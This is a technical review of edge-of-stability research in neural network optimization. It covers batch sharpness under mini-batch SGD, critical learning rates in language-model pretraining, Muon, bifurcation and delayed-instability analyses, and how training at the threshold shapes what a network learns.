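Suppose a model has a single weight and every mini-batch loss is a parabola with its minimum at zero. Half of the batches have curvature 10 and the other half 30, so the full-batch curvature is 20. At a learning rate of 0.09, the full-batch threshold is 22.2, so full-batch training converges. With mini-batches, each step multiplies the error by either 0.1 or −1.7. The squares of these factors average 1.45, so the average squared error grows by 45% per step.

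The steep batches do more harm than the flat ones can undo. If the batch curvature has mean S and variance V, the average squared error shrinks only when

S + V/S < 2/η

Here V is 100, so the left side is 25 and the learning rate has to be below 0.08. At η = 0.08, the full-batch curvature can reach only 20 before training becomes unstable, although 2/η is 25. Smaller batches vary more, which lowers the limit further.

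A real network has many weights, and its batches differ in both where the minimum is and how steep the loss is, but the pattern is the same. Under mini-batch training, full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower the level further.

### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle at 2/η. Let g_B and H_B be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a mini-batch B. They define batch sharpness as

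E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

where E is the average over random mini-batches. This is the average curvature of the mini-batch loss along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches that have large gradients. One training step changes the loss on its own batch by about −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_Bᵀ H_B g_B. On average, this change is zero exactly when batch sharpness is 2/η. Above that value, a typical step overshoots even on the batch that produced it.

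Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, and ran further tests on 32,000 images and on a second data set. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it for every batch size and learning rate they show. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at about the same time, at a lower level that depended on the batch size and on how training had gone up to that point.

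A plateau at 2/η does not prove that batch sharpness controls stability, because a similar ratio is near 2/η whenever the weights fluctuate without making net progress, even in a gently curved valley where only noise keeps them moving. That ratio uses the full-batch Hessian in place of H_B and divides by the squared length of the full-batch gradient. In these experiments it was near 2/η for most of training, including the period when sharpness was still rising.

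Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the learning rate or batch size partway through training. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batches caused a catapult, but only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold, so if it had controlled stability, there would have been no catapult. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batches made batch sharpness start rising again. These interventions are the best evidence that batch sharpness, or something close to it, marks the stability limit for mini-batch training of image networks.

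The experiments did not include momentum or Adam. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds momentum and finds that its effect reverses with batch size. Batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches, and the level where it settles approaches the full-batch momentum threshold, 2(1 + β)/η, for large ones. At β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the two levels are 20 and 380.

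This happens because noise dominates small-batch gradients, so they do not regularly alternate in sign and cancel. Each gradient keeps contributing to later steps, so momentum multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − β), the amplification Lee and Lee corrected for.

### The stochastic sharpness gap

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* offers a formula for how far below 2/η the full-batch sharpness settles. It adds gradient noise to the self-stabilization equations of Damian and colleagues. In those equations, the oscillation balances progressive sharpening when its average squared size is 2α/‖∇S‖², where α is the sharpening rate, and without noise it keeps that size only at a sharpness of 2/η. Noise keeps pushing the weights up the valley walls, so the oscillation would grow too large unless the sharpness fell below 2/η, where each step shrinks it a little. The two effects balance when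 the gap is

2/η − S ≈ ησ²‖∇S‖²/(4α)

Here σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient along the steepest direction. It is inversely proportional to batch size, so halving the batch should double the gap.

The experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a learning rate of 0.01, which puts 2/η at 200:

| Network | Batch size | Sharpness at the plateau | Gap from full-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
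| Fully connected, tanh | all images | 207.8 | none |
| Fully connected, tanh | 1,000 | 207.4 | 0.4 |
| Fully connected, tanh | 50 | 190.8 | 17 |
| Convolutional | all images | 202 | none |
| Convolutional | 50 | 131 | 71 |

Across five batch sizes from 50 to 1,000, the gap in the tanh network was proportional to batch size to the power −1.27, compared with a predicted −1. This supports the general trend but does not test the predicted size of the gap, because the prediction was rescaled to match the measurement at a batch size of 50. The derivation also assumes that the noise is fairly small and that the shape of the valley stays constant.

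Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law that held across their networks. Part of the disagreement may arise because they measured the gap from 2/η, while *SGD at the Edge of Stability* measures it from the sharpness of a full-batch run. In the tanh network, the run with batches of 1,000 ended with a sharpness above 200, so it had no gap when measured from 2/η.

The two papers also disagree about the cause. In the formula, only the variance of the gradient matters, while the cause in the example with curvatures 10 and 30 is variation in curvature from batch to batch. Andreyev and Beneventano compared training on batches of 16 with full-batch training plus artificial noise. Sharpness leveled off below 2/η when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training images, which also varies the curvature. It rose to 2/η when they added random numbers to the gradient, even when those numbers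 had the same variance for each weight as real mini-batch gradients.

This favors varying curvature as the cause but does not rule out the formula. Noise can match the variance of every weight and still be much weaker along the steepest direction, which is the only direction included in the formula.

### Language-model pretraining

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, take a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and replace the loss with its local quadratic approximation. They then find the learning rate at which training on that quadratic would start to diverge. If this critical rate is close to the rate in use, they count the run as being at the edge of stability.

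Negative curvature complicates this test. The loss of a language model curves downward in some directions. On a quadratic with curvature −k, each step multiplies the error by 1 + ηk, so the error grows at every learning rate η. Real training remains stable because the loss does not keep curving downward forever.

Cai and colleagues say a checkpoint is at the edge of convexity if its smallest eigenvalue is negative but small in magnitude compared with the largest. In their experiments, this means at most a tenth as large in magnitude. They found this state throughout language-model pretraining. Unlike the edge of stability, it has no critical learning rate.

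Measuring this small negative eigenvalue on a single mini-batch exaggerates the negative curvature. At one checkpoint, the most upward-curving direction was nearly the same on ten different mini-batches, but the most downward-curving directions were almost perpendicular to one another, so the downward curvature seen on any one batch is mostly specific to that batch. Cai and colleagues used a version of power iteration that draws a fresh batch at every step, which averages out these batch-specific effects.

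With that estimate, the test for the edge of stability goes as follows:

1. Compute gradients and curvatures at the checkpoint's weights, and freeze Adam's divisors.
2. Add a bowl-shaped penalty just strong enough to cancel the most negative curvature.
3. Run the optimizer on this quadratic for 25 or 50 steps at several learning rates around the one in use, with the same sequence of batches each time.
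4. Take the lowest rate at which the weights move farther than a cutoff of 100,000 as the critical rate. If it is within 10% of the actual rate, the checkpoint is at the edge.

In one example, the quadratic was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Adam's threshold predicts such a sudden change. With β₁ = 0.9 and no batch noise, a learning rate 2% above the threshold multiplies the error by about 1.26 per step, or by more than 100,000 over 50 steps.

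Cai and colleagues applied the test to over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. They trained models of 43, 104, 344 and 787 million parameters with AdamW, mostly on web text. At many checkpoints in all four sizes, the critical learning rate was close to the one used in training. They found the same result in two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with plain mini-batch gradient descent.

The edge of stability was common but not universal:

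- **Batch size.** Runs with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences spent more of their training at the edge than runs with 256. With small enough batches, the quadratic was stable at every learning rate tested once the early phase of training was over.
- **Learning-rate decay.** Training schedules usually lower the learning rate toward the end. After a drop, the critical rate was above the new rate. Sometimes it came back down and the run returned to the edge, but after a large enough drop it stayed higher for the rest of the run.
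- **Very high rates.** At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only about a tenth of the actual one. The quadratic exploded, but real training continued and ended with a higher loss than at better rates.

Across five data sets, the edge tended to appear at a larger batch size where training could use larger batches without a noticeable loss in quality. This is only suggestive, since there is one point per data set. Cai and colleagues raised the learning rate and weight decay in proportion to the square root of the batch size, as is common practice. Their small-batch runs therefore also had lower learning rates, so batch size alone may not explain why the edge disappeared.

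Most of the runs used the 43-million-parameter model. The researchers chose a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and removed text with rare tokens from their measurements. Adam's divisors for rarely seen tokens are tiny, so these tokens can dominate the preconditioned curvature. This problem would be harder to avoid in commercial models, which have much larger vocabularies.

Kalra and colleagues studied a larger model using critical sharpness, a measure that takes less compute. They find the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss, then divide 2 by that rate. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss. It doesn't require Hessian-vector products, which some of the fast software used for large models does not support.

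In small language models trained with AdamW, preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate was warming up, stayed at Adam's threshold while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level.

For OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the only measurement is of critical sharpness, taken from public checkpoints. Critical sharpness fell quickly at first and then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale, but it does not show that the model was at the edge of stability. The learning rate fell throughout this period, so there was no fixed threshold for the sharpness to hover at.

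### Where the definitions disagree

The example with batch curvatures of 10 and 30 shows how far apart these measures can be. At a learning rate of 0.08, 2/η is 25, and they give four different answers about the same run:

| Measure | Value | Learning rate at its threshold | Position at a rate of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch sharpness | 20 | 0.1 | below the edge |
| Batch sharpness | 28 | 0.071 | past the edge |
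| Critical rate, as Cai and colleagues define it | 0.08 | 0.08 | at the edge |
| Critical sharpness | 10 or 30, depending on the batch | 0.2 or 0.067 | below or past the edge |

Batch sharpness is the highest of the averages because steep batches have larger gradients and so get more weight. It measures whether a step overshoots on its own batch, which is a stricter test than whether errors grow over many batches. At a learning rate of 0.075, for instance, batch sharpness is above 2/η, but the average squared error still shrinks by 19% per step.

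This conflicts with Andreyev and Beneventano's theorem that mini-batch gradients grow exponentially on a quadratic once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a fixed multiple of η. Making both curvatures 100 times larger and the learning rate 100 times smaller leaves the 19% unchanged but makes the required margin negligible, so the theorem must need another condition. Their experimental evidence does not depend on the theorem.

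Cai and colleagues' definition has a different weakness. It uses an average over all possible sequences of batches, which a few unlucky sequences can dominate, while their test follows a single sequence. In the example, a typical sequence converges at any rate below 0.133, so the test would usually put the critical rate well above 0.08. The difference is probably much smaller for a language model, because its large batches resemble one another more closely.

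Cai and colleagues point out that their definition reduces to the original one under full-batch training. Batch sharpness instead becomes the curvature along the gradient. In an image network trained with full batches, Kalra and colleagues found that this curvature stayed nearly constant while the sharpness climbed, and then jumped to 2/η. The two definitions would therefore differ early in that run and agree once it reached the threshold.

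The disagreement matters most for small batches. Image networks reached the edge at every batch size when judged by batch sharpness, while language models trained with small batches did not reach it when judged by the critical rate. The experiments also used different networks, optimizers and data. Measuring both quantities in one small-batch language-model run would show whether the disagreement comes from the definitions or the models.

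### Muon and larger models

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It splits the matrix of averaged gradients into separate directions and gives them all about the same strength, so its steps are nearly the same size however large the gradient is. An oscillation therefore cannot grow exponentially, and exceeding a threshold need not lead to the kind of divergence seen in gradient descent.

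In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a small tanh network on part of CIFAR-10 with full batches. They wrote Muon's step as a preconditioned step and found that the preconditioned sharpness rose above (2 + 2μ)/η, where μ = 0.9 is the momentum, and training did not diverge. They suspect that Muon's steps are poorly aligned with the steepest preconditioned direction but did not test this.

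Muon does appear to have an edge of stability when curvature is measured in a way that fits its steps. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalized sharpness, the largest curvature over all steps of a given size, with size measured differently for each optimizer. In the paper's experiments, this sharpness rose and then oscillated around or above 2/η for a family of optimizers that includes a close relative of Muon without momentum.

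In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in language models, mostly using Muon without momentum. In a model with 130 million parameters, the generalized sharpness approached 2/η at all four learning rates they tried. But successive steps were almost perpendicular, whereas in a period-2 orbit each step exactly reverses the previous one. With momentum of 0.95, successive steps pointed in broadly the same direction.

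They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters, but measured only the angle between its steps and whether the curvature along each step was just enough to cancel the expected drop in loss. The curvature result matched the prediction. This is weak evidence of an edge because the gains and losses from individual steps have to nearly cancel over a long run, which is also why the corrected measure in *The Road Taken* is weak evidence.

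In the 130-million-parameter model, doubling the learning rate partway through training at first made the average step raise the loss. The run recovered and finished with a lower loss on new text than the run that kept the original rate. A learning rate above the point where steps stop lowering the loss can therefore still be useful.

These studies did not measure generalized sharpness in a language model trained using Muon with its usual momentum, or at 1 billion parameters. For AdamW, the largest model in the critical-rate test has 787 million parameters, and the only measurement at 7 billion shows sharpness rising but does not locate a threshold. None of the studies covers larger models or reinforcement learning.

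## Whether bifurcation analysis describes real training

*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) describes a minimum that loses stability in a flip bifurcation when the sharpness passes 2/η, after which training continues near the period-2 orbit created there. This claim is stronger than saying that many optimizers settle at a threshold, which does not by itself make the edge of stability a bifurcation.

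The mathematics behind this claim assumes a smooth update rule that stays the same from step to step, a fixed point that loses its stability, a single multiplier that reaches −1, a control parameter that is constant or changes slowly, and little noise. Full-batch gradient descent meets the first assumption exactly if the learning rate is constant and the network's units are smooth, like tanh, but the other assumptions are more doubtful.

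### A valley floor in place of a fixed point

Training usually reaches the threshold while the loss is still falling and the gradient isn't zero, so there is no fixed point to lose stability. With cross-entropy there may be no minimum at any finite weights, because a network that already classifies every example correctly can often lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs. Farid trained a tiny transformer at a wide range of learning rates, and none of the 144 successful runs settled at a fixed point.

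The usual fix is to treat the valley floor as an equilibrium for motion across the valley, while letting the weights drift along it. This is a good approximation if the floor hardly changes during one oscillation. In Berthier's two-weight example, the weights swing back and forth every two steps, while the sharpness takes hundreds or thousands of steps to rise by 1. We can therefore treat the floor as a fixed point when calculating where the oscillation starts to grow.

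It is not close enough for Gan's convergence theorem, which covers only runs that start near a minimum.

### Several critical directions

The theory of the flip bifurcation reduces a problem with many weights to one dimension. If one multiplier is −1 and the rest are smaller than 1 in size, nearby runs collapse onto a curve. The stability of the oscillation then depends on the motion along that curve, so a single number, the first Lyapunov coefficient, can determine it. If several multipliers reach −1 together, the runs collapse onto a higher-dimensional surface, and one coefficient is no longer enough.

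When only one parameter changes, two multipliers would almost never reach −1 together, because several conditions would have to hold at once. For k directions to sit exactly at the threshold, the part of the Hessian that acts on them must equal 2/η times the identity matrix. That imposes k(k + 1)/2 conditions, which is 3 for two directions and 10 for four.

Cohen and colleagues describe training with several eigenvalues at the threshold at once as more common than training with just one there, and Farid's transformer typically had four above it. This is probably because self-stabilization holds each eigenvalue near the threshold once it arrives, so they accumulate. Gan's theorem does not cover this case, and the motion generally has no steady state to settle into.

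### Sharpness as a self-adjusting control parameter

In a textbook experiment, the experimenter raises a parameter past its critical value and beyond, at a rate that doesn't depend on how the system responds. On the double well, raising the learning rate this way takes a run from a steady minimum to alternation, then to longer cycles, chaos and divergence.

Training doesn't follow this route because the sharpness depends on the weights. In the self-stabilization equations, progressive sharpening raises the sharpness by ηα at each step, while an oscillation of size x lowers it by ½ηβx². Without the oscillation, the sharpness would pass through the critical value as in a textbook sweep, but the oscillation keeps it hovering there. Farid describes this as training keeping its own bifurcation parameter at the threshold.

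This makes it less clear what is bifurcating. If x and the sharpness are both variables, the equations already have a steady alternation at a sharpness of 2/η before the run reaches it, and they don't change when it does. A bifurcation appears only if we treat the sharpness as a fixed parameter and ask how x behaves.

Freezing a slow variable is a standard method, but it is justified only when the other variable responds much faster. Here x changes sign at every step, but its size changes slowly near the threshold because each step multiplies it by a number close to 1. In the earlier example with η = 0.3, the oscillation took about 80 steps after the crossing to grow large enough to stop the sharpness from rising. The sharpness and the size of the oscillation change at similar speeds, so freezing the sharpness stops being justified soon after the crossing.

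The learning rate of an entire run is a better candidate for a control parameter, because the experimenter sets it from outside. For the VGG image network, it has a critical value of about 0.0009, below which the sharpness never reaches the threshold and the run never reaches the edge of stability. But runs above and below this value might both end at a minimum, in which case their long-run motion is the same.

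Itin compares the edge of stability to self-organized criticality, in which a slow buildup and a fast release keep a system near a critical point. In a sandpile, the standard example, added grains steepen the slope and avalanches flatten it. Progressive sharpening corresponds to the added grains. The comparison captures how sharpness hovers near the instability threshold, which the flip bifurcation alone does not, but Itin offers it as an analogy and derives nothing from it.

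### Period-2 orbit or self-stabilization cycle

Since the weights change sides of the valley at every step in both a period-2 orbit and a self-stabilization cycle, observing that they alternate doesn't distinguish the two. The differences appear over longer stretches, or when something disturbs the run:

| | Period-2 orbit around a fixed minimum | Self-stabilization with one unstable direction |
|---|---|---|
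| What sets the size of the oscillation | how far the sharpness at the minimum exceeds 2/η | how fast training is sharpening |
| Size over time | constant | rises and falls, with a period of about 2π/(η√(2α)) steps for small cycles |
| After a small kick | returns to the same orbit | moves to a different cycle, which may then fade slowly |
| If the valley floor stops sloping | continues | pushes the sharpness below 2/η and dies out |

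The loss curve is a poor way to tell a settled period-2 orbit from a self-stabilization cycle. If the valley is symmetric, the loss is the same on both sides, so it doesn't alternate even in a perfect period-2 orbit. A better measurement is the displacement along the steepest direction, with the sign of every second value reversed. A settled orbit then gives a flat line, while a self-stabilization cycle gives a slow wave that is out of phase with the sharpness.

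When the cycles shrink, as they tend to in real networks with one unstable direction, the oscillation settles into a steady alternation. This looks like the orbit of a flip bifurcation, but its size should still follow the sharpening rate. Cohen and colleagues correctly predicted that size in an image transformer without relying on any excess sharpness, which is good evidence that self-stabilization causes the oscillation. Levelling the valley floor would test this more directly, but their experiments did not do so.

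Both mechanisms appear in the same network in Itin's experiments, which used momentum optimizers that shorten the step when the momentum is large. On a quadratic, this rule can create a stable period-2 orbit above the usual threshold, because the oscillation grows only until the steps are short enough, given the curvature, to stop the growth. For example, if the sharpness is 1.75 times the threshold, the steps shrink by a factor of 1.75.

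In a tanh network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the sharpness rose to 1.75 times the threshold in one run, and the shorter steps compensated for it almost exactly. Across 178 runs that spent time above the threshold with well-behaved versions of the rule, the median sharpness was 1.006 times the threshold after correcting for the shorter steps. A stable orbit was therefore available above the usual threshold, but most runs did not stay on it. With two of the rules, the network's own feedback brought the sharpness back to within 1% of the usual threshold by the end of all 80 runs at the larger learning rates. A third rule left the sharpness as high as 3.32 times the threshold.

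### Delayed loss of stability

When a parameter passes slowly through a critical value, a system can stay near its equilibrium long after the equilibrium has become unstable. Any displacement shrinks while the equilibrium is stable, so it may be tiny when the parameter reaches the critical value, and it then needs time to grow back. Anatoly Neishtadt developed the theory of this delay in the 1980s, and Itin applies it to gradient descent with momentum.

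Let R be the sharpness divided by the stability threshold, so that R = 1 at the edge. Suppose that R rises steadily, starting from R_in. If each step multiplies the size of a small displacement by about m(R), the displacement returns to its starting size at R_out, where

∫ log m(R) dR = 0, taken from R_in to R_out

Under the entry–exit relation, growth above the threshold has to undo all the shrinking below it. In the limit of slow sweeps, the relation does not depend on the sweep's speed, because halving the speed doubles the number of steps on both sides of the threshold.

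With momentum of 0.9, m is √0.9, or about 0.95, at almost every R below the threshold. Above the threshold, m rises steeply, to 1.17 at R = 1.01 and 1.77 at R = 1.1. Growth is much faster than shrinking, so a sweep exits soon after it crosses the threshold. A sweep that starts at half the threshold exits at 1.080 times the threshold, and one that starts at a tenth of it exits at 1.118 times.

The delay is much longer without momentum. For plain gradient descent, m is |1 − 2R|, and a sweep from R = 0.75 exits at about R = 1.30. In the version of Berthier's example where nothing pushes the weights across the valley, the sharpness might start at 5. A small displacement then does not regain its original size until the sharpness is about 8.7, past the threshold of 6.67. The feedback can therefore start too late to prevent divergence.

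#### The controlled sweep

Itin tested the theory in a tanh network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on 2,000 small images of clothing with full batches and momentum of 0.9. After 1,500 steps of ordinary training, Itin reset the learning rate at every step so that R rose almost linearly. A second copy of the network started with a tiny displacement along the steepest direction and used the same learning rates.

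The experiment measured the difference between the two copies along that direction. The unkicked copy serves as a moving reference, so the test doesn't need a true fixed point. The prediction came from two linear equations, one for the displacement and one for its momentum, which used the measured sharpness and the actual learning rates and had no fitted parameters.

In 81 sweeps, the difference shrank by up to eight orders of magnitude and grew back as predicted. In the median run, the prediction error never exceeded 0.041% of the difference at that moment. The predicted exit step was correct in every run. When R rose by 0.003 per step, the network left at R = 1.115 after starting at 0.1, and at R = 1.020 after starting at 0.9. The entry–exit relation gives 1.118 and 1.029 in the limit of a very slow sweep.

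This confirms the linear part of the theory unusually precisely, but under favorable conditions. The network was already well trained, the kick was too small to activate the feedback, and Itin varied R externally by changing the learning rate. These conditions recreate the textbook setting in a neural network, so the experiment does not test what happens once the oscillation is large enough to change the sharpness.

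#### How noise erases the delay

Noise keeps the displacement from shrinking indefinitely. Once the displacement has shrunk to the size that noise maintains, the exit depends on the noise and the speed of the sweep, and no longer on the starting point.

Itin added random numbers to each component of the second copy's gradient. At a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹, the exit still depended on the start and ranged from 1.090 to 1.020. At 10⁻⁷, it was between 1.05 and 1.06 for every start up to R = 0.5. At 10⁻⁵, the exit came as soon as the sharpness crossed the threshold. Mini-batch noise is probably much larger than this in most training, so the exit there is unlikely to depend much on the starting point.

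Noise also blurs the threshold itself. Below it, gradient noise of variance σ² along the steepest direction produces fluctuations in the weights with a variance of

ησ² / (2S(1 − R))

where S is the sharpness. If the sharpness rises from half the threshold to 99% of it at a fixed learning rate, this variance increases about 25-fold. The weights are therefore already swinging widely before they reach the threshold, and there is no sharp onset to find. For mini-batch training, even the choice of curvature to compare with 2/η is disputed, as the results on batch sharpness show.

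#### When sharpness rises by itself

In Itin's ordinary full-batch training of the tanh network with momentum, R rose by at most about 0.01 per step as it crossed the threshold, and overshot it by at most 6%. A 32-layer ResNet sharpened much faster. Across 15 runs, some of which used the step-shortening rules, R tended to overshoot more when sharpening was faster, as the theory predicts. In nine runs, R rose by at least 0.04 per step and peaked at 2.0 to 3.6 times the threshold, while in the slower runs it stayed below 1.2 times the threshold.

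However, 11 of these 15 peaks were higher than any the simplified model produced from the starting displacements Itin tried. The sharpness rose and fell back within one or two hundred steps, too fast for a settled oscillation to form. The assumption that the parameter changes slowly therefore looks reasonable for the tanh network and poor for the ResNet.

### A transformer across learning rates

Farid's experiment comes closest to producing a bifurcation diagram for a language model, although the model is tiny. It has one transformer block with two attention heads, and it learns to predict the next symbol in 64 short sequences. The sequences draw on 12 possible symbols, and the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. Farid trained the model by full-batch gradient descent at 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, and repeated the sweep with three combinations of data and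 starting weights.

Farid removed the slow downward trend from the last 400 losses of each run, then calculated the correlation between each fluctuation and the next. A correlation of −1 means perfect alternation.

| Learning rate | Median correlation in the three sweeps |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | −0.99 to −0.97 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above | −0.66 to −0.32 |

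The loss alternated almost perfectly at small learning rates and became increasingly irregular at larger ones. In two of the three sweeps, learning rates that worked were mixed with ones that failed near the upper limit. In one of these sweeps, training diverged at a rate of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47.

This resembles the double well's route from alternation to chaos. But on the double well, a higher learning rate moves the run farther above the threshold, whereas in the transformer the sharpness adjusted to each learning rate. The 144 successful runs all ended between 1.00 and 1.21 times their own threshold, although their learning rates differed by a factor of about 100. On the double well, nearly all values between 1.00 and 1.21 times the threshold would produce a stable period-2 orbit, so distance above the threshold on a loss like that does not explain the irregular runs. Farid does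 not claim to have found a sequence of period doublings, since 400 steps on a drifting loss are too few to identify longer periods.

Even the regular runs were more complicated than simple period-2 orbits. At a learning rate of 0.137, the loss spectrum had a peak at one cycle every two steps and a broad band of slow variation in the size of the oscillation. A self-stabilization cycle would produce this slow variation, but several interacting directions could also produce it.

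Farid examined 26 of the runs in more detail. At every point checked, two to six eigenvalues exceeded 2/η, with a median of four. The largest was 5% to 14% above 2/η. The median angle between the steepest directions at successive steps was 86 degrees, whereas an oscillation along one fixed direction would give an angle near zero. The top eigenvalues were so close together that they changed order from one step to the next.

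The curvature along the actual steps nevertheless equaled 2/η to within 0.2%. Both measurements can be correct because the steps were only partly aligned with the steepest direction. The match is weak evidence about bifurcations, since Litman's identity implies that it holds on average.

Farid also measured how quickly nearby runs separate. Every two steps, the fastest-growing separation changed by a factor of between 0.9998 and 1.019. A small difference hardly changes at the lower value and doubles in about 75 steps at the upper one, which is weak chaos. Several unstable directions might explain the irregular motion, but they were also present at rates near 0.05, where the loss alternated regularly, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

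Sharpness estimates depend on how they are made. In these runs, a shortcut that starts each estimate from the previous eigenvector gave values only 2% to 7% above the threshold. The shortcut averages over eigenvectors that keep changing places. Cohen and colleagues measure the Hessian midway between successive iterates rather than at the iterates, which can also change the result. Small differences from 2/η therefore mean little unless sharpness is measured the same way.

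### ReLU units and changing learning rates

Gan's theorem requires the loss to have four continuous derivatives. The loss of a ReLU network does not, because it has kinks wherever a unit switches on or off for some training example. For example, a loss with one weight could have a continuous slope but a curvature of 10 to the left of its minimum and 30 to the right. A ReLU network can have a minimum like this if it fits its data perfectly at a point where a unit switches.

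At a learning rate of 0.12, a step from the right multiplies the error by −2.6 and a step from the left multiplies it by −0.2. Together the two steps multiply it by 0.52, so the run converges even though the sharpness on the right is 30 and 2/η is only 16.7. The actual limit on the learning rate is 1/10 + 1/30, or about 0.133. Above that, the error grows without bound, because the update multiplies large and small errors by the same factors, so larger oscillations are not damped. There is therefore no small stable orbit, and no first Lyapunov coefficient to calculate.

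The kinks may matter less in large networks. With thousands of training examples, they can be so small and close together that a wide oscillation effectively averages over them. But derivatives calculated at a single point still miss the jumps nearby, which plausibly explains why the central flow became less accurate as Cohen and colleagues changed a smooth unit into a ReLU. The lower accuracy does not show that the feedback disappears.

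Changing the learning rate causes a different problem, because it changes the update rule during the run. Farid notes that training data whose statistics change over time have the same effect, and that this limits which classical theorems apply. Self-stabilization can keep the sharpness close to the moving threshold if the changes are slow, but when the learning rate falls quickly, the threshold rises faster than the sharpness can.

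We can estimate when this happens from the earlier example, where η = 0.3 and the sharpness rises by 0.003 per step. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps, the threshold initially rises by 0.0067 per step, faster than the sharpness, so the run leaves the edge immediately. Over 10,000 steps, the threshold initially rises by 0.00067 per step, so the run stays at the edge until the learning rate has fallen to about 0.18, assuming that α stays constant. Every such schedule leaves the edge eventually, since the threshold goes to infinity as the learning rate goes to zero. This fits the language-model runs of Cai and colleagues that did not return to the edge after a large drop in the learning rate.

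Warm-up, in which the learning rate rises at the start of training, is closer to Itin's controlled sweep. If the sharpness were constant, a linear warm-up that reached the threshold after 1,000 steps would raise R by 0.001 per step, which was the slowest speed in that experiment. But the sharpness also changes during warm-up, and mini-batch noise would probably remove most of the delay.

### Description, explanation and prediction

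Whether bifurcation analysis works depends on whether it is meant to describe training, explain it, or make quantitative predictions about it. A description only has to fit what people observe. An explanation has to identify a cause, and changing that cause has to change the result. A quantitative prediction has to match later measurements without anyone adjusting the theory to fit them.

| | Toy models | Small full-batch networks | Large training runs |
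|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Exact, including period doubling and chaos | Good for the start of the oscillation, incomplete when several directions are unstable | Partial: some runs are near a stability limit, but a period-2 orbit is not established |
| Explanation | Proved for particular losses | Strong for self-stabilization, weak for a flip bifurcation on its own | Indirect |
| Quantitative prediction | Thresholds, orbits and their stability | Accurate for controlled sweeps and often for averaged paths, poor for the ResNet's overshoot | Mostly limited to the stability threshold |

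For small networks, the flip bifurcation correctly identifies which multiplier becomes unstable and explains why the weights alternate. It does not explain why the sharpness stays at the threshold, and the theory that does explain this treats sharpness as a variable rather than a parameter. The most successful predictions are also limited to displacements small enough to obey linear equations, in Itin's case, or to averages, in the case of the central flow, so they do not follow a nonlinear oscillation step by step.

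For large runs, the critical-rate test of Cai and colleagues uses a local quadratic approximation. It can locate a stability limit, but a quadratic has no first Lyapunov coefficient that could make a period-2 orbit stable. To test for such an orbit, researchers would have to track a large model's weights along its unstable directions for several hundred consecutive steps, because checkpoints saved thousands of steps apart cannot show whether the motion repeats every two steps.

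## How training at the threshold changes what a network learns

A network's weights can swing back and forth without changing what it does, since each swing largely undoes the one before. But the push toward lower sharpness builds up over many steps, so the network may end up responding differently to some inputs.

### Which examples gain at the threshold

The best causal evidence comes from Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to tell automobiles from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used full batches, squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the threshold of 200, they split the run into two copies. They left the learning rate unchanged in one copy, which stayed at the edge of stability. They halved it in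 the other, which raised the threshold to 400 and let the sharpness climb again.

They compared the copies at equal values of the learning rate times the number of steps, so the slower copy took two steps for each step of the faster one. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and tracked four groups of 50 images:

| Group | Images | Alignment with the steepest direction | Copy in which the loss fell faster |
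|---|---|---|---|
| Input-outliers | typical images shifted far away from the other class, with correct labels | 0.68 | at the edge |
| Output-outliers | typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | at the edge |
| Boundary points | images whose nearest neighbors are split about evenly between the classes | 0.09 | with the halved rate |
| Inliers | images close to the average of their class | 0.02 | with the halved rate |

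Alignment here is the squared cosine of the angle between the group's gradient and the top eigenvector, so it runs from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). The values are medians measured soon after the sharpness reached the threshold.

The theory of self-stabilization predicts a trade-off like this. At the edge, the average motion of the weights includes an extra push of −(α/β)∇S, where α is the sharpening rate and β = ‖∇S‖². If ℓₖ is the loss on group k, the push changes it at the rate

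−(α/β) ∇ℓₖ · ∇S

A group therefore gains if moving toward lower sharpness lowers its loss. Not every image can gain, because the push toward lower sharpness raises the loss on the whole training set, where ∇L · ∇S equals −α. This increase has a rate of α²/β while progressive sharpening continues.

Kwag and colleagues mostly measured alignment with the steepest direction as a stand-in for ∇ℓₖ · ∇S. When they computed both, the two measures identified the same leading group at 77% of checkpoints, compared with 25% by chance. The stand-in is good enough to rank the groups most of the time, but it provides little information about the inliers, whose gradients are almost perpendicular to the steepest direction.

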